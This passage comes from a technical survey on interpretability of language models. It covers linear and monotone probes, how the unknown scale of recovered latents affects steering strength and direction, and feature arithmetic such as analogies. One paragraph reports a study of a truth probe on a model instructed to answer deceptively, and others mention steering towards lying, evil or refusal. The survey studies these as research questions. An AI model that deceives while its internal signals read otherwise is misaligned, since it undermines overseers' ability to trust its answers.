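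AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, projected activations onto a line and measured the gaps between numbers near successive powers of ten. The ratio of each gap to the previous one would be 10 on an evenly spaced number line and 1 on a logarithmic one. When they chose the line without using the numbers as labels, the ratio was between 0.5 and 1.4 in all six models. When they chose it by a linear method that used the numbers as targets, the ratio ranged from 1.2 to about 15. The two methods selected different layers, which confounds the comparison, but the results suggest that a probe trained to predict plain numbers can find a line that hides the logarithmic compression.

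*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compares the distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best layers of a Llama model, differences in logarithms explained 83–88% of the variance in these distances, while plain differences explained 14–32%. Cacioli argues that linear probes still succeed because a smooth curve is nearly straight over short stretches. A linear probe for the logarithm fitted perfectly at every layer, but this is weak evidence because, with 4,096 activations and only 26 numbers, it could have fitted almost any other target just as well. Cacioli also notes that any smooth monotone compression would give similar distance results, so they do not show that the representation is specifically logarithmic.

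### Readable properties that the network does not use

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* separates two claims that researchers often conflate. The first, which is the only one a probe tests, is that a linear map can predict a feature from a given layer, to within a stated error and on a stated set of inputs. The second is that the network uses this representation, so that changing it changes the output in the corresponding way.

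In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show how much a linear probe's accuracy can differ from its direction's effect on the model's output. They trained linear probes to predict people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B. To test a probe's direction, they replaced one person's activation along it with another person's and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match the second person's.

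| Direction | Prediction error | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained on the swaps themselves | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The least-squares probe predicted best on the data used to fit it, but swapping along its direction was no better than doing nothing. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ times the sum of the squared weights, predicted less well on that data but roughly halved the error after the swap. Emneby and colleagues had chosen λ based on how well the swaps worked. The least-squares probe did worse than the ridge probe on people left out of the fitting, so testing on new data would have revealed the problem. The same test did not reveal it in a toy transformer, where the least-squares probe was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on new data, but changing activations along its directions had almost no effect on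 the output.

The explanation lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

w = cov/(σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance with the target, σ² is the variance along that direction and n is the number of examples. Least squares has λ = 0. A direction with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001 then gets a weight of 10, while one with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 gets only 0.5. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.01 and 0.45.

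This remedy depends on the units of the coordinates. Multiplying the first direction by 100 raises its variance to 1 and its covariance to 0.1. The ridge weight is then 0.09, equivalent to 9 in the old units, so the penalty now has little effect. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* makes the general point that such a penalty is compatible with rotations and reflections but not with arbitrary linear maps. A network's own activations have given units, but when latents are identified at best up to scale, their units are arbitrary, and so the penalty suppresses an arbitrary set of directions.

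*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with the model instructed to answer deceptively. The researchers ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely they matched the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing shared features flipped 13–27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The high rate for shared features is partly a result of selecting them for their influence on the answer. The result for probe-only features is more informative, because removing them shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones did but seldom changed the model's answer.

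Other work also finds that the effect of readable information on a model's output varies by layer, position and model. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, although interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. Zhu and colleagues could read a number's value at every later position in the prompt, but replacing the activations at most of those positions barely affected the sum. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) finds that relations between broader and narrower concepts are readable in all four models it tests but often have little influence on word predictions in Qwen3 14B.

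A model can answer wrongly even when a linear probe can read the right answer from its activations. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked small models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A linear probe on Llama-2-7B was right 98% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 51% of the time.

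### What a failed probe shows

A linear probe can fail to recover information that a network contains and uses. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its usual linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The network solved about 95% of the validation problems, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20% right. In some training runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too.

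Saurez and colleagues conclude that linear probes usually work because standard transformers pass information through linear steps, so anything those steps read must be linearly available. Their theorem doesn't determine the scale, because it requires only that a linear readout equal g(feature) for some function g, which could be a logarithm or a cube.

A probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong version of a property to test. The survey describes a network trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A stone's colour depends on both whose stone it is and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of these two facts determines it. Elementwise maps cannot cause this kind of failure, and fitting a curve to each coordinate cannot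 fix it.

### Probes that allow for an unknown scale

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) propose that if a family of probes contains one that can read a property from one version of a representation, it should also contain, for each equivalent version, a probe that gives the same readings. They prove that if the equivalent versions are related by affine maps and the family has a fixed number of adjustable coefficients, the family must consist of the polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the simplest useful case.

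For elementwise ambiguity, the same principle rules out linear and polynomial probes. A family that contains the coordinate ẑ_i must also contain every permitted function h(ẑ_i), and a fixed number of coefficients can't represent all of these functions. The three options below are progressively less simple.

For a claim about a single latent, one can use isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing sequence of values closest to the targets. It sorts the cases by ẑ and, wherever the targets go down, replaces the out-of-order neighbours with their average. Targets of 1, 3, 2 and 4 become 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4. Because the method uses only the order of the inputs, every increasing re-expression of ẑ gives the same fitted values. If the coordinate might be reversed, one can also fit a non-increasing sequence and keep whichever fits better.

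*Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes using this method to turn scores into calibrated probabilities and notes that it has no settings to tune. The method can assign the same probability to different scores, which may slightly change the AUROC. Its main limitation is that it handles only one latent at a time.

**An additive monotone model.** For several latents, the natural choice is

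y = c + Σ_i g_i(ẑ_i),

where each g_i always increases or always decreases. When y is linear in the true latents and the maps are continuous, g_i = w_i h_i⁻¹ fits exactly, whatever the maps are. In the shop example, a curve that sends 0, 1 and 2 back to 0, 2 and 3 restores the sums of 3, 3 and 4, and a cutoff of 3.5 works again.

*Additive isotone regression* (2007) covers models of this kind. One way to fit them is backfitting, which fits one curve at a time to what the others leave unexplained and repeats until the curves stop changing. *A Geometrical Approach to Iterative Isotone Regression* (2012) combines backfitting with isotonic regression for a related problem. Gradient-boosted trees are another option. As *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) notes, standard software can force their predictions to be monotone in each input, and limiting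 each tree to a single input keeps the model additive.

Each fitted curve combines a weight w_i with an unknown scale, so we can't extract the weight from it. A perfect fit also doesn't show that y is linear in the latents, because size + brightness and log size + brightness³ are both additive and monotone. We can still compare the effects of particular changes, measured in units of y. For example, if replacing plate A's size with plate B's raises the predicted price by 3, it does so whatever scale we use for size.

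Even fitting a separate curve to each latent requires latents that vary separately. If large plates are always bright, the data cannot determine how much of the effect comes from size and how much from brightness. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe several ambiguities in additive models and urge caution in calling them interpretable. Each coordinate must also already correspond to a separate latent. Raw activations may mix latents, in which case there is no particular reason to fit a separate curve to each activation.

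A neural network used as a probe can learn both nonlinear functions of individual latents and interactions between latents. On a task about agreement between tokens, Lee and Kondor found that adding an interaction term, the product of two linear readings, raised AUROC by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points over linear probes.

A strong probe can learn the task itself. A sufficiently powerful one could even work from the raw text and ignore the network under study, so its success would not show what that network had computed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that an expressive probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 as a safeguard. They train the probe on arbitrary labels, and if it learns these as well as the real ones, its success is due to its own capacity. Researchers still disagree about how complex a probe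 should be, so *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports both linear and nonlinear probes.

For recovered latents, it is more informative to fit all three kinds of multi-latent probe (linear, additive monotone and flexible) and compare them on new data. If the additive monotone probe clearly beats the linear one, the likely cause is a curved scale. If only the flexible probe does well, the property may depend on an interaction or a non-monotone curve, or the probe may have learned the task by itself. Control tasks can help tell these explanations apart.

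## Steering vectors and steering strength

To steer a network, a researcher estimates a vector v, chooses a strength α, adds αv to the activations at some layer, and interprets the change in the output. The unknown scale of a latent complicates every step except the addition, which is arithmetic on known numbers.

### Estimating the vector

The usual estimate of a steering vector is the difference of means between inputs that show the concept and inputs that do not. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) justifies this estimate using optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. If both sets of activations are Gaussian with the same covariance, the optimal map shifts every point by the difference of the means. Whether that condition holds depends on the scale, because a nonlinear change of scale generally makes a Gaussian distribution non-Gaussian.

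A difference of means can even have the wrong sign, because an elementwise map can reverse the order of two averages. Suppose a network activation equals the logarithm of a plate's size, and a researcher wants a vector that makes plates larger. The positive examples have sizes 1 and 9, and the negative ones have sizes 4 and 5. The positive plates are larger on average (5 versus 4.5), but their average logarithm is smaller (1.10 versus 1.50). The difference along this activation is therefore −0.40, so adding the vector makes plates smaller.

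One can check for this by sorting two sets of equal size and comparing them rank by rank. If the positive set is at least as high at every rank and higher at some, its mean is higher on every increasing scale. If the comparison changes direction between ranks, as it does in the example (1 against 4 at the bottom, 9 against 5 at the top), some increasing scale reverses the sign of the difference in means. The result of the check is the same on every increasing scale, so it works even when h is unknown. Sets that do not overlap always pass, which is a good reason to use strongly contrasting examples.

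If the two sets differ in several latents, re-expressing them also changes the ratios between the vector's components. The step from size 1 and brightness 1 to size 2 and brightness 2 is (1, 1), but cubing brightness makes it (1, 7).

### How far a given strength moves the latent

Suppose the recovered latent is ẑ = h(z) and steering raises it by α. The true latent then changes by

h⁻¹(h(z) + α) − z.

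Adding α to h(z) generally changes the latent by an amount that depends on its starting value z. If h is the logarithm, adding 1 multiplies the latent by e, so 1 moves to about 2.72 and 10 to about 27.2. If h is the cube, adding 1 moves 0 to 1 but 2 only to the cube root of 9, about 2.08. For small α the change is roughly α/h′(z), so the latent moves least where h is steepest.

When h(z) = az + b, the change is α/a from every starting point. Identification up to scale would provide this. Conversely, if h is continuous and, for each strength, the latent moves by the same amount from every starting point, h must be affine. Checking only one strength does not establish that h is affine. For example, h(z) = z + 0.1·sin(2πz) is invertible, and adding 1 to h(z) moves every z by exactly 1. But adding 0.5 moves 0 to 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.91, which are changes of 0.5 and 0.66.

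Sometimes a steered value doesn't correspond to any true value of the latent. If h is tanh, recovered values lie between −1 and 1, so adding 1 to 0.5 gives 1.5, which is outside that range. The network will still produce an output, but we can't describe the intervention as setting the true latent to some value.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, give an example of how uneven the effects of equal steps can be. They looked for directions in the activations of Llama 2 13B that vary together with a numeric property, such as a person's birth year or a town's population. They then added multiples of these directions and asked the model for the number. Lacking a principled way to choose strengths, they used the range of values that the direction took on their training examples, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. These are some of the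 answers for the population of Zittau, a German town:

| Strength | Population given by the model |
|---|---|
| −1.0 | 12,000 |
| −0.2 | 25,000 |
| 0 | 40,000 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.4 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 7.5 billion |
| 1.0 | 7.5 billion |

The answers follow almost the same order as the steering strengths, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But equal steps in strength neither add equal amounts to the answer nor multiply it by equal factors. Raising the strength from zero to 0.2 multiplies the answer by more than 30,000, and raising it by another 0.2 leaves the answer unchanged. Order is less reliable in the other worked example. Steering along the direction most closely related to birth year moves the answer for Karl Popper's birth year from 1902 to 1941 at full positive strength and to 1815 at full negative strength, but the answer drops to 1619 at some strengths in between.

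Evidence for ordered representations of number is mixed. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined the 20 sparse autoencoder features that varied most with a number's order of magnitude, at several layers of two Gemma models. None rose or fell steadily with magnitude, whereas four or five of the 20 did for bracket nesting depth. This does not directly contradict the Zittau result, because each feature could respond most to a different range of numbers while a direction combining many of them is still monotone. Bassi and Tomar did not test whether changing these representations alters the models' output.

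Steering along a well-ordered coordinate may also work poorly. Cacioli added multiples of a magnitude direction to a Llama model's activations while the model judged which of two quantities was larger. At an early layer, this shifted the model's answer probabilities by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as random directions did. At the later layer where distances between numbers were most clearly logarithmic, the magnitude direction had little more effect than random directions.

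### Strengths relative to observed activations

Researchers often state steering strengths relative to observed activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) steered Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet by fixing sparse autoencoder features at multiples of their maximum activation, typically between −10 and 10 times that maximum. Most of these values lie outside the features' normal range.

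This convention corrects for an unknown scale factor, but not for a shift or a nonlinear map. Suppose the largest true value of a latent z is 2, so five times the maximum is 10. If the recovered latent is 3z, its maximum is 6 and five times that is 30, which again corresponds to a true value of 10. If it is z + 1, its maximum is 3 and five times that is 15, which corresponds to a true value of 14. If it is z³, its maximum is 8 and five times that is 40, which corresponds to a true value of about 3.42. If it is log z, five times the maximum corresponds to a true value of 2⁵ = 32. "Five times the maximum activation" is therefore a reproducible setting for one encoder, but it can correspond to different true values in different encoders.

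*Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) finds that the same raw steering strength α may be large enough to affect one model but too small for another, so it scales α by each model's average nonzero feature activation. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to make a Llama model fixate on the Eiffel Tower, finds that the best strength was about half the typical size of a layer's activations. The range of good values was narrow, and it was hard to find one that worked across prompts.

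Experiments in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) suggest that the same steering strength has different effects in different models. Instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.2 were 1.21 and 1.33 times as sensitive to steering as their base versions, while for Qwen2.5 the ratio was 1.01. The paper recommends about 0.005 as a safe starting strength for every model it tests. That value may be useful for starting a search, but these differences are a reason to be cautious about claims that one strength suits all models.

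Steering strengths also aren't comparable between features of a single model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measures the smallest strength α at which steering a sparse autoencoder feature pushes a model's refusals past a set threshold. Features whose directions have many close neighbours tend to need a much smaller α, since steering along such a direction also moves the activations along its neighbours.

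### Doses that survive re-expression

If we know whether h is increasing or decreasing, we can tell whether steering raises or lowers the latent. When h is increasing, a positive α raises the latent, as long as the steered value is in the range of h.

Clamping, which sets the recovered latent to a fixed value c, moves the true latent to h⁻¹(c) wherever it started. We may not know what size that is, but every plate gets the same one, and we can choose c by copying the recovered value from a plate whose size we want. Only clamping to c = 0 needs extra justification, because the zero of a recovered latent need not correspond to the absence of anything.

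Clamping also has practical advantages. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026) uses clamping on a system that generates speech piece by piece, with each piece depending on the last. In such a system, the effects of adding a fixed vector at every step can accumulate, but a clamp makes no further change once the activation has reached its target. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* also found clamping more effective than adding a vector, as clamping made the model mention the tower more without making its text less fluent.

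One can also state steering strength in quantiles. "Move this plate from the median size to the 84th percentile" describes the same change on every increasing scale, because h maps the 84th percentile of size to the 84th percentile of the recovered latent. On a decreasing scale, the 84th percentile becomes the 16th. One has to specify a reference population, since the 84th percentile of one workshop's plates may be the median of another's. Quantiles also cannot describe values outside the observed range, so they cannot express most settings of ten times the maximum.

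Some steering methods come close to this. *LinEAS* (2025) trains a map that makes one set of activations resemble another, and measures the resemblance by sorting each coordinate's values and comparing the sorted lists. Sorting pairs the smallest value in one set with the smallest in the other, and so on upwards, and these pairs stay the same under any increasing map of the coordinate. But LinEAS fits affine maps, as does a related method, AcT, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes. An affine map that fits the pairs on one scale generally won't fit them on another. For example, if sizes 1, 2 and 3 pair with 2, 4 and 6, doubling fits exactly, but after adding 1 to each size and taking logarithms, the same pairs no longer lie on a straight line.

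Steering strength can also be measured by its effect on behaviour, without reference to the latent. *One Vector or Many?* compares steering methods at equal α and again at equal toxicity of the output. Stronger steering reduces toxicity more but usually makes the output less fluent, so at equal α a method may look better or worse just because of the length of its vector. For the second comparison, the strength of the simple difference-of-means vector is chosen so that its output is as toxic as the other method's.

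### Curved responses from a linear representation

As the steering strength α increases, the share of outputs that show a concept often rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives such curves from a model that computes its outputs linearly from its representation until the last step, so a curve of this shape does not establish that the network represents the concept on a nonlinear scale.

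In the model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the vocabulary splits into groups of tokens (words or pieces of words), one for each concept. Each context also belongs to one concept, and every token is more likely after a context of its own concept. Training assigns each context a vector, and a matrix W turns this vector into one score per token, called a logit. Softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to give probabilities. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that training has reproduced the probabilities in the data exactly. Their steering vector is the mean vector of contexts that belong to the target concept minus the mean vector of contexts that do not.

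Adding αv to a context's vector adds αWv to its logits, so each logit is a straight-line function of α. The probability of token t after context c becomes

p_α(t | c) = p(t | c)·e^(αM(t)) / Σ_s p(s | c)·e^(αM(s)).

Here M(t) is the average log probability of t after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. It is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. Differentiating gives

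dp_α(t)/dα = p_α(t)·(M(t) − M̄_α),

where M̄_α is the average of M under the steered probabilities. Steering shifts probability towards tokens with high M, so M̄_α rises with α. A token becomes more likely as long as its own M is above this average and less likely once the average has overtaken it. This gives their first theorem: most tokens rise to a single peak and then fall. Tokens with the highest M always rise, tokens with the lowest always fall, and off-target tokens peak at lower strengths than target tokens.

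For example, suppose "despair" (M = 2) and "sad" (M = 1) belong to the target concept, and "table" (M = −1) is off-target.

| α | despair | sad | table | despair or sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 38% | 51% | 49% |
| 2 | 41% | 50% | 9% | 91% |
| 4 | 86% | 14% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The probability of "sad" rises and then falls, while the total in the last column follows an S-shaped curve. By the second theorem, this total, which is the probability of the target concept, always increases with α and follows a tanh curve after a relabelling of α. The tanh result is weaker than it may seem, since any continuous curve that always increases between two limits is a tanh curve after some relabelling.

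The third theorem concerns cross-entropy, the standard measure of a language model's prediction error. Near α = 0, the error grows in proportion to α², so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the increase in error. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, because real transformers normalise their activations, the output at very large strengths depends only on the steering vector and no longer on the prompt, so the error levels off.

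They tested these predictions on eleven language models with between 9 million and 8 billion parameters, using 12 concepts such as joy, lying and medicine. Tokens whose probability rises and then falls as steering strength increases appeared across the models, though the pattern was less clear for steering at early layers. To measure concept probability, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each strength and had another language model judge whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were S-shaped, but early layers and harder concepts such as lying gave less regular ones. When they steered a small Gemma model towards "evil", the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. Stricter instructions to the judge removed most of that rise, so a bend in a response curve may come from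 the measurement.

So a curved response isn't evidence that the coordinate is bent, because the softmax alone can curve the response. The jumps in the model's answer for Zittau's population could arise in the same way. If steering gradually raises the logit for "1.3 billion", the answer changes abruptly when that logit overtakes the one for "40,000".

Plotting the log ratio of two tokens' probabilities removes the effect of the softmax. In the table, this value for "despair" and "sad" is −2.2, −1.2, −0.2 and 1.8, which is a straight line in α. The log odds of the whole concept still curve slightly, because its two tokens respond at different rates. In a real network, normalisation and the later layers can add more curvature. Even a straight line wouldn't show that the latent itself changes linearly with α. If an activation holds the logarithm of size and the logits are linear in that activation,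 the log ratios are linear in α while size grows exponentially.

In practice, one can choose a steering strength without resolving these questions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output visibly degenerates, then picking a lower strength that makes the concept most frequent while keeping the increase in prediction error under a chosen limit.

### Curved paths through activation space

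A latent can also follow a curve through activation space, so that no single direction represents it. This differs from an elementwise bend, which only changes the spacing of values along a coordinate. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied such curves in Llama 3.1 8B with questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for each answer, fitted a smooth curve s(u) through the averages, and compared two ways of moving from one answer to another:

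- linear steering, (1 − t)·s(u₀) + t·s(u₁), which takes the straight line between the endpoints;
- manifold steering, s((1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁), which moves along the curve.

When the concept was age, distances along the curve correlated at 0.999 with distances between the model's output distributions, measured along a similar curve, while straight-line distances correlated at only 0.36. For weekdays, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.89. Moving along the curve shifted probability through neighbouring answers in order, such as Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving in a straight line made probability jump between non-neighbouring answers, and sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any weekday.

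Reparametrizing u changes how quickly manifold steering moves along the curve but not the path it follows. The answers therefore come in the same order, but the point "halfway from Monday to Friday" depends on how u labels the curve. *Curveball Steering* (2026) varies the curvature in synthetic data. In these data, straight-line steering fails badly once the curvature is high, and its disadvantage grows with steering strength because larger steps leave the region where the data lie.

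### Different vectors with the same effect

Even the choice of v may not be unique, because some vectors can be added to it without changing the later layers' output. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath identify these vectors with the null space of the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations. To a linear approximation, steering with strength α changes the logits by αJv, so adding any v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 to v leaves that change the same.

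This ambiguity comes from the null space of J, not from the elementwise maps. If the logits depend only on the first of two activations, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) have identical effects, whether the first activation holds a plate's size or its logarithm. If J has no null space, v is unique, but we still don't know how far v moves the latent.

The algebra alone does not establish the claim about real networks, because J differs from prompt to prompt and an equivalent vector must work for all of them. If J is (1, 0) for one prompt and (0, 1) for another, each has a null space, but only the zero vector belongs to both. J may also have no exact null space when there are many more logits than activations. The practical question is then whether large changes to v have small effects.

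Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at the middle layer. For each of five traits, including formality and truthfulness, they computed a steering vector v from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added random unit vectors orthogonal to v and compared the outputs on 100 new prompts, using classifiers to score the trait. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated outputs as equivalent when d was below 0.2. The average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

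These values are small, but the change to v may be small too. If v has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees, so we would expect similar outputs whether or not the added vector lies in a null space. Whether 0.2 is a sensible cutoff also depends on how much steering itself shifts the trait. A difference of 0.12 standard deviations is negligible if v shifts the trait by 2, but not if v shifts it by 0.15.

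A further experiment in the paper controls for length by adding a vector perpendicular to v and equally long, then measuring how far the logits move. Adding it to v moved them 54% to 105% as far as v itself had moved the unsteered logits. A vector with no effect would give 0%. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length, with ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. But a ratio below 1 is expected even without a null space. If all three vectors have equally large effects in unrelated directions, adding one changes the logits by one such effect, while replacing v removes one effect and adds another, which moves the logits √2 times as far. The expected ratio is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the Qwen ratios run from 0.67 to 0.73.

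The paper also compares v with the direction in which the activations for the same prompts vary most. The two vectors differed considerably in direction, with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet d stayed below 0.27 for every trait and model. However, the comparison has no unsteered baseline, and the outputs would also be similar if both vectors had almost no effect.

The most striking case, sentiment in Llama with a cosine of −0.54 and a d of 0.19, makes this worry more serious. If two vectors of equal length at that angle had the same linear effect, the part of the second perpendicular to the first would have to make up for the part that points the opposite way. It would need 1.8 times the effect of the first vector per unit of length, whereas a component in a null space would have no effect. The sign of a direction of greatest variation is also arbitrary, so the method could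 have returned the reversed vector. If the vector had a strong effect, reversing it should change the result considerably.

The paper estimates that between 86% and 94% of activation space has no effect on the output, but it bases this on the number of directions in which activations vary across 200 prompts. Activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so most of a space with thousands of dimensions will look empty whatever the network does. Steering along a direction in which activations rarely vary may still have a strong effect, and the paper acknowledges that it has not shown that the directions with little variation are the same as those with no effect on the output. In a separate test across different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to compute v. The paper attributes this to classifier variance,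 but d already divides by the spread of the scores, so more spread alone would make it smaller.

The experiments therefore do not establish equivalence, though the algebraic point holds wherever a shared null space exists. A more convincing test would be to pick directions that barely affect the logits on one set of prompts, then add them to v on a new set of prompts, at a length comparable to v's own. It would also include the unsteered output and the effect of −v, and show that any remaining difference is a small fraction of v's effect.

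## Adding and subtracting features

Feature arithmetic relies on two properties that researchers often group together as "linear features". Olah (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, calls them composition as addition and intensity as scaling. If features compose by addition, the representation of a large, bright plate is the sum of contributions from its size and its brightness. If intensity works by scaling, doubling a feature's intensity doubles its contribution. Olah calls a representation linear only if it has both properties, but identification up to elementwise maps can support only claims about addition.

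### Sums across latents and scaling within one

Suppose the activations are a sum with one term for each latent,

a = c + Σ_i f_i(z_i),

where each f_i returns a vector. If the recovered latents are ẑ_i = h_i(z_i), substituting z_i = h_i⁻¹(ẑ_i) gives

a = c + Σ_i g_i(ẑ_i), with g_i(ẑ_i) = f_i(h_i⁻¹(ẑ_i)).

This is again a sum with one term for each latent, whatever the invertible functions h_i are.

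If each term is also proportional to its latent, so that f_i(z_i) = z_i·W_i for some fixed direction W_i, then the new term is h_i⁻¹(ẑ_i)·W_i. It still lies along W_i, but it is proportional to ẑ_i only if h_i multiplies by a constant. When h_i is the logarithm, the term is e^ẑ_i·W_i, so doubling ẑ_i from 1 to 2 multiplies the term by about 2.7.

Affine maps, by contrast, keep a linear representation linear, but a sum with one term per latent can lose that form if some of its terms are nonlinear. For example, let a = z_1² + z_2, and let the recovered latents be ẑ_1 = z_1 + z_2 and ẑ_2 = z_2. Then a = (ẑ_1 − ẑ_2)² + ẑ_2, which contains the product −2ẑ_1ẑ_2 and so cannot be written as a sum with one term per recovered latent.

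To test for additivity, pick two values p and q of one latent and two values r and s of another, hold everything else fixed, and compute the interaction

a(q, s) − a(q, r) − a(p, s) + a(p, r).

The interaction is zero for every choice of values and every pair of latents if the representation is additive. The test uses the same four inputs whatever scale we use for the latents, so we can run it without knowing h. An accurate linear probe does not show that the representation is additive. If the activations are (z_1, z_2, z_1z_2), a probe can recover both latents perfectly, but the third activation has an interaction of (q − p)(s − r).

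### Which arithmetic survives

The best-known example of feature arithmetic is king − man + woman = queen. Suppose two latents, royalty and gender, describe each word. In the recovered coordinates, gender cancels in king − man, leaving only h(royal) − h(common). Queen − woman leaves the same difference, so the equation holds for every elementwise map h. More generally, two offsets are equal under every elementwise map if both pairs differ only in the same latent, with the same start and end values. The other latents can differ between the pairs as long as they are constant within each pair.

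Equal steps along a graded latent do not meet this condition, because the step from size 1 to size 2 and the step from size 2 to size 3 start and end at different values. On the log scale, sizes 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.69 and 1.10, so the steps are no longer equal. The table shows the results of doing the arithmetic on log size and converting the answer back.

| Operation | Using size | Using log size |
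|---|---|---|
| Start at 2 and add the step from 1 to 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Start at 1 and add twice the step from 1 to 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Take the midpoint of 1 and 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Average 1, 3 and 9 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Start at 1, add the step from 1 to 2, then the step from 2 to 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Start with a dim plate of size 1 and add the difference between bright plates of sizes 3 and 1 | 3 | 3 |

The last two rows agree because every value that h distorts either cancels or is the final answer.

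Language models seem to space several quantities unevenly. Cacioli tested plain numbers, durations from one second to one year, and distances from one metre to 1,000 km. In all 96 combinations of model, quantity and layer in the main analysis, the distances between activations followed differences between the logarithms of the values more closely than differences between the values themselves. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1 km to 2 km is as long as the step from 10 km to 20 km. If the two steps also point in the same direction, adding "2 km minus 1 km" to the representation of 10 km would give something closer to 20 km than to 11 km.

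An analogy claim that survives re-expression is well defined, but it can still be false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens, and analogies worked much better there. A typical analogy, shortened to three tokens, is (2 1 7) − (3 1 0) + (3 5 0) = (2 5 7). The candidate nearest to the computed vector was correct 99.2% of the time, even though the candidates included the sequences used in the sum, which earlier evaluations had excluded.

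Their explanation is that the network's state is approximately a sum of terms, one for each token-position pair. Subtracting (3 1 0) from (3 5 0) cancels every term except those for the second position. This explanation treats the tokens as labels, so it doesn't imply that replacing 1 with 5 has the same effect as replacing 2 with 6.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect sums. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) consider linear classifiers trained by gradient descent to recognise several binary concepts from an embedding, the vector a model computes for an image. They require a classifier trained on any permitted subset of the concept combinations to classify all combinations correctly, and to give the same probabilities whichever subset it was trained on. They prove that each embedding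 must then be a sum of one vector per concept, and that the changes due to different concepts must be at right angles. Requiring identical probabilities is demanding, and they describe it as an idealisation. The embeddings of existing vision models such as CLIP, SigLIP and DINO split only partly into such sums, but those that split more fully also generalise better to unseen combinations. Because the theorem covers only binary concepts, it does not determine how the values of a graded concept are spaced.

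### Dependence on the outcome's scale

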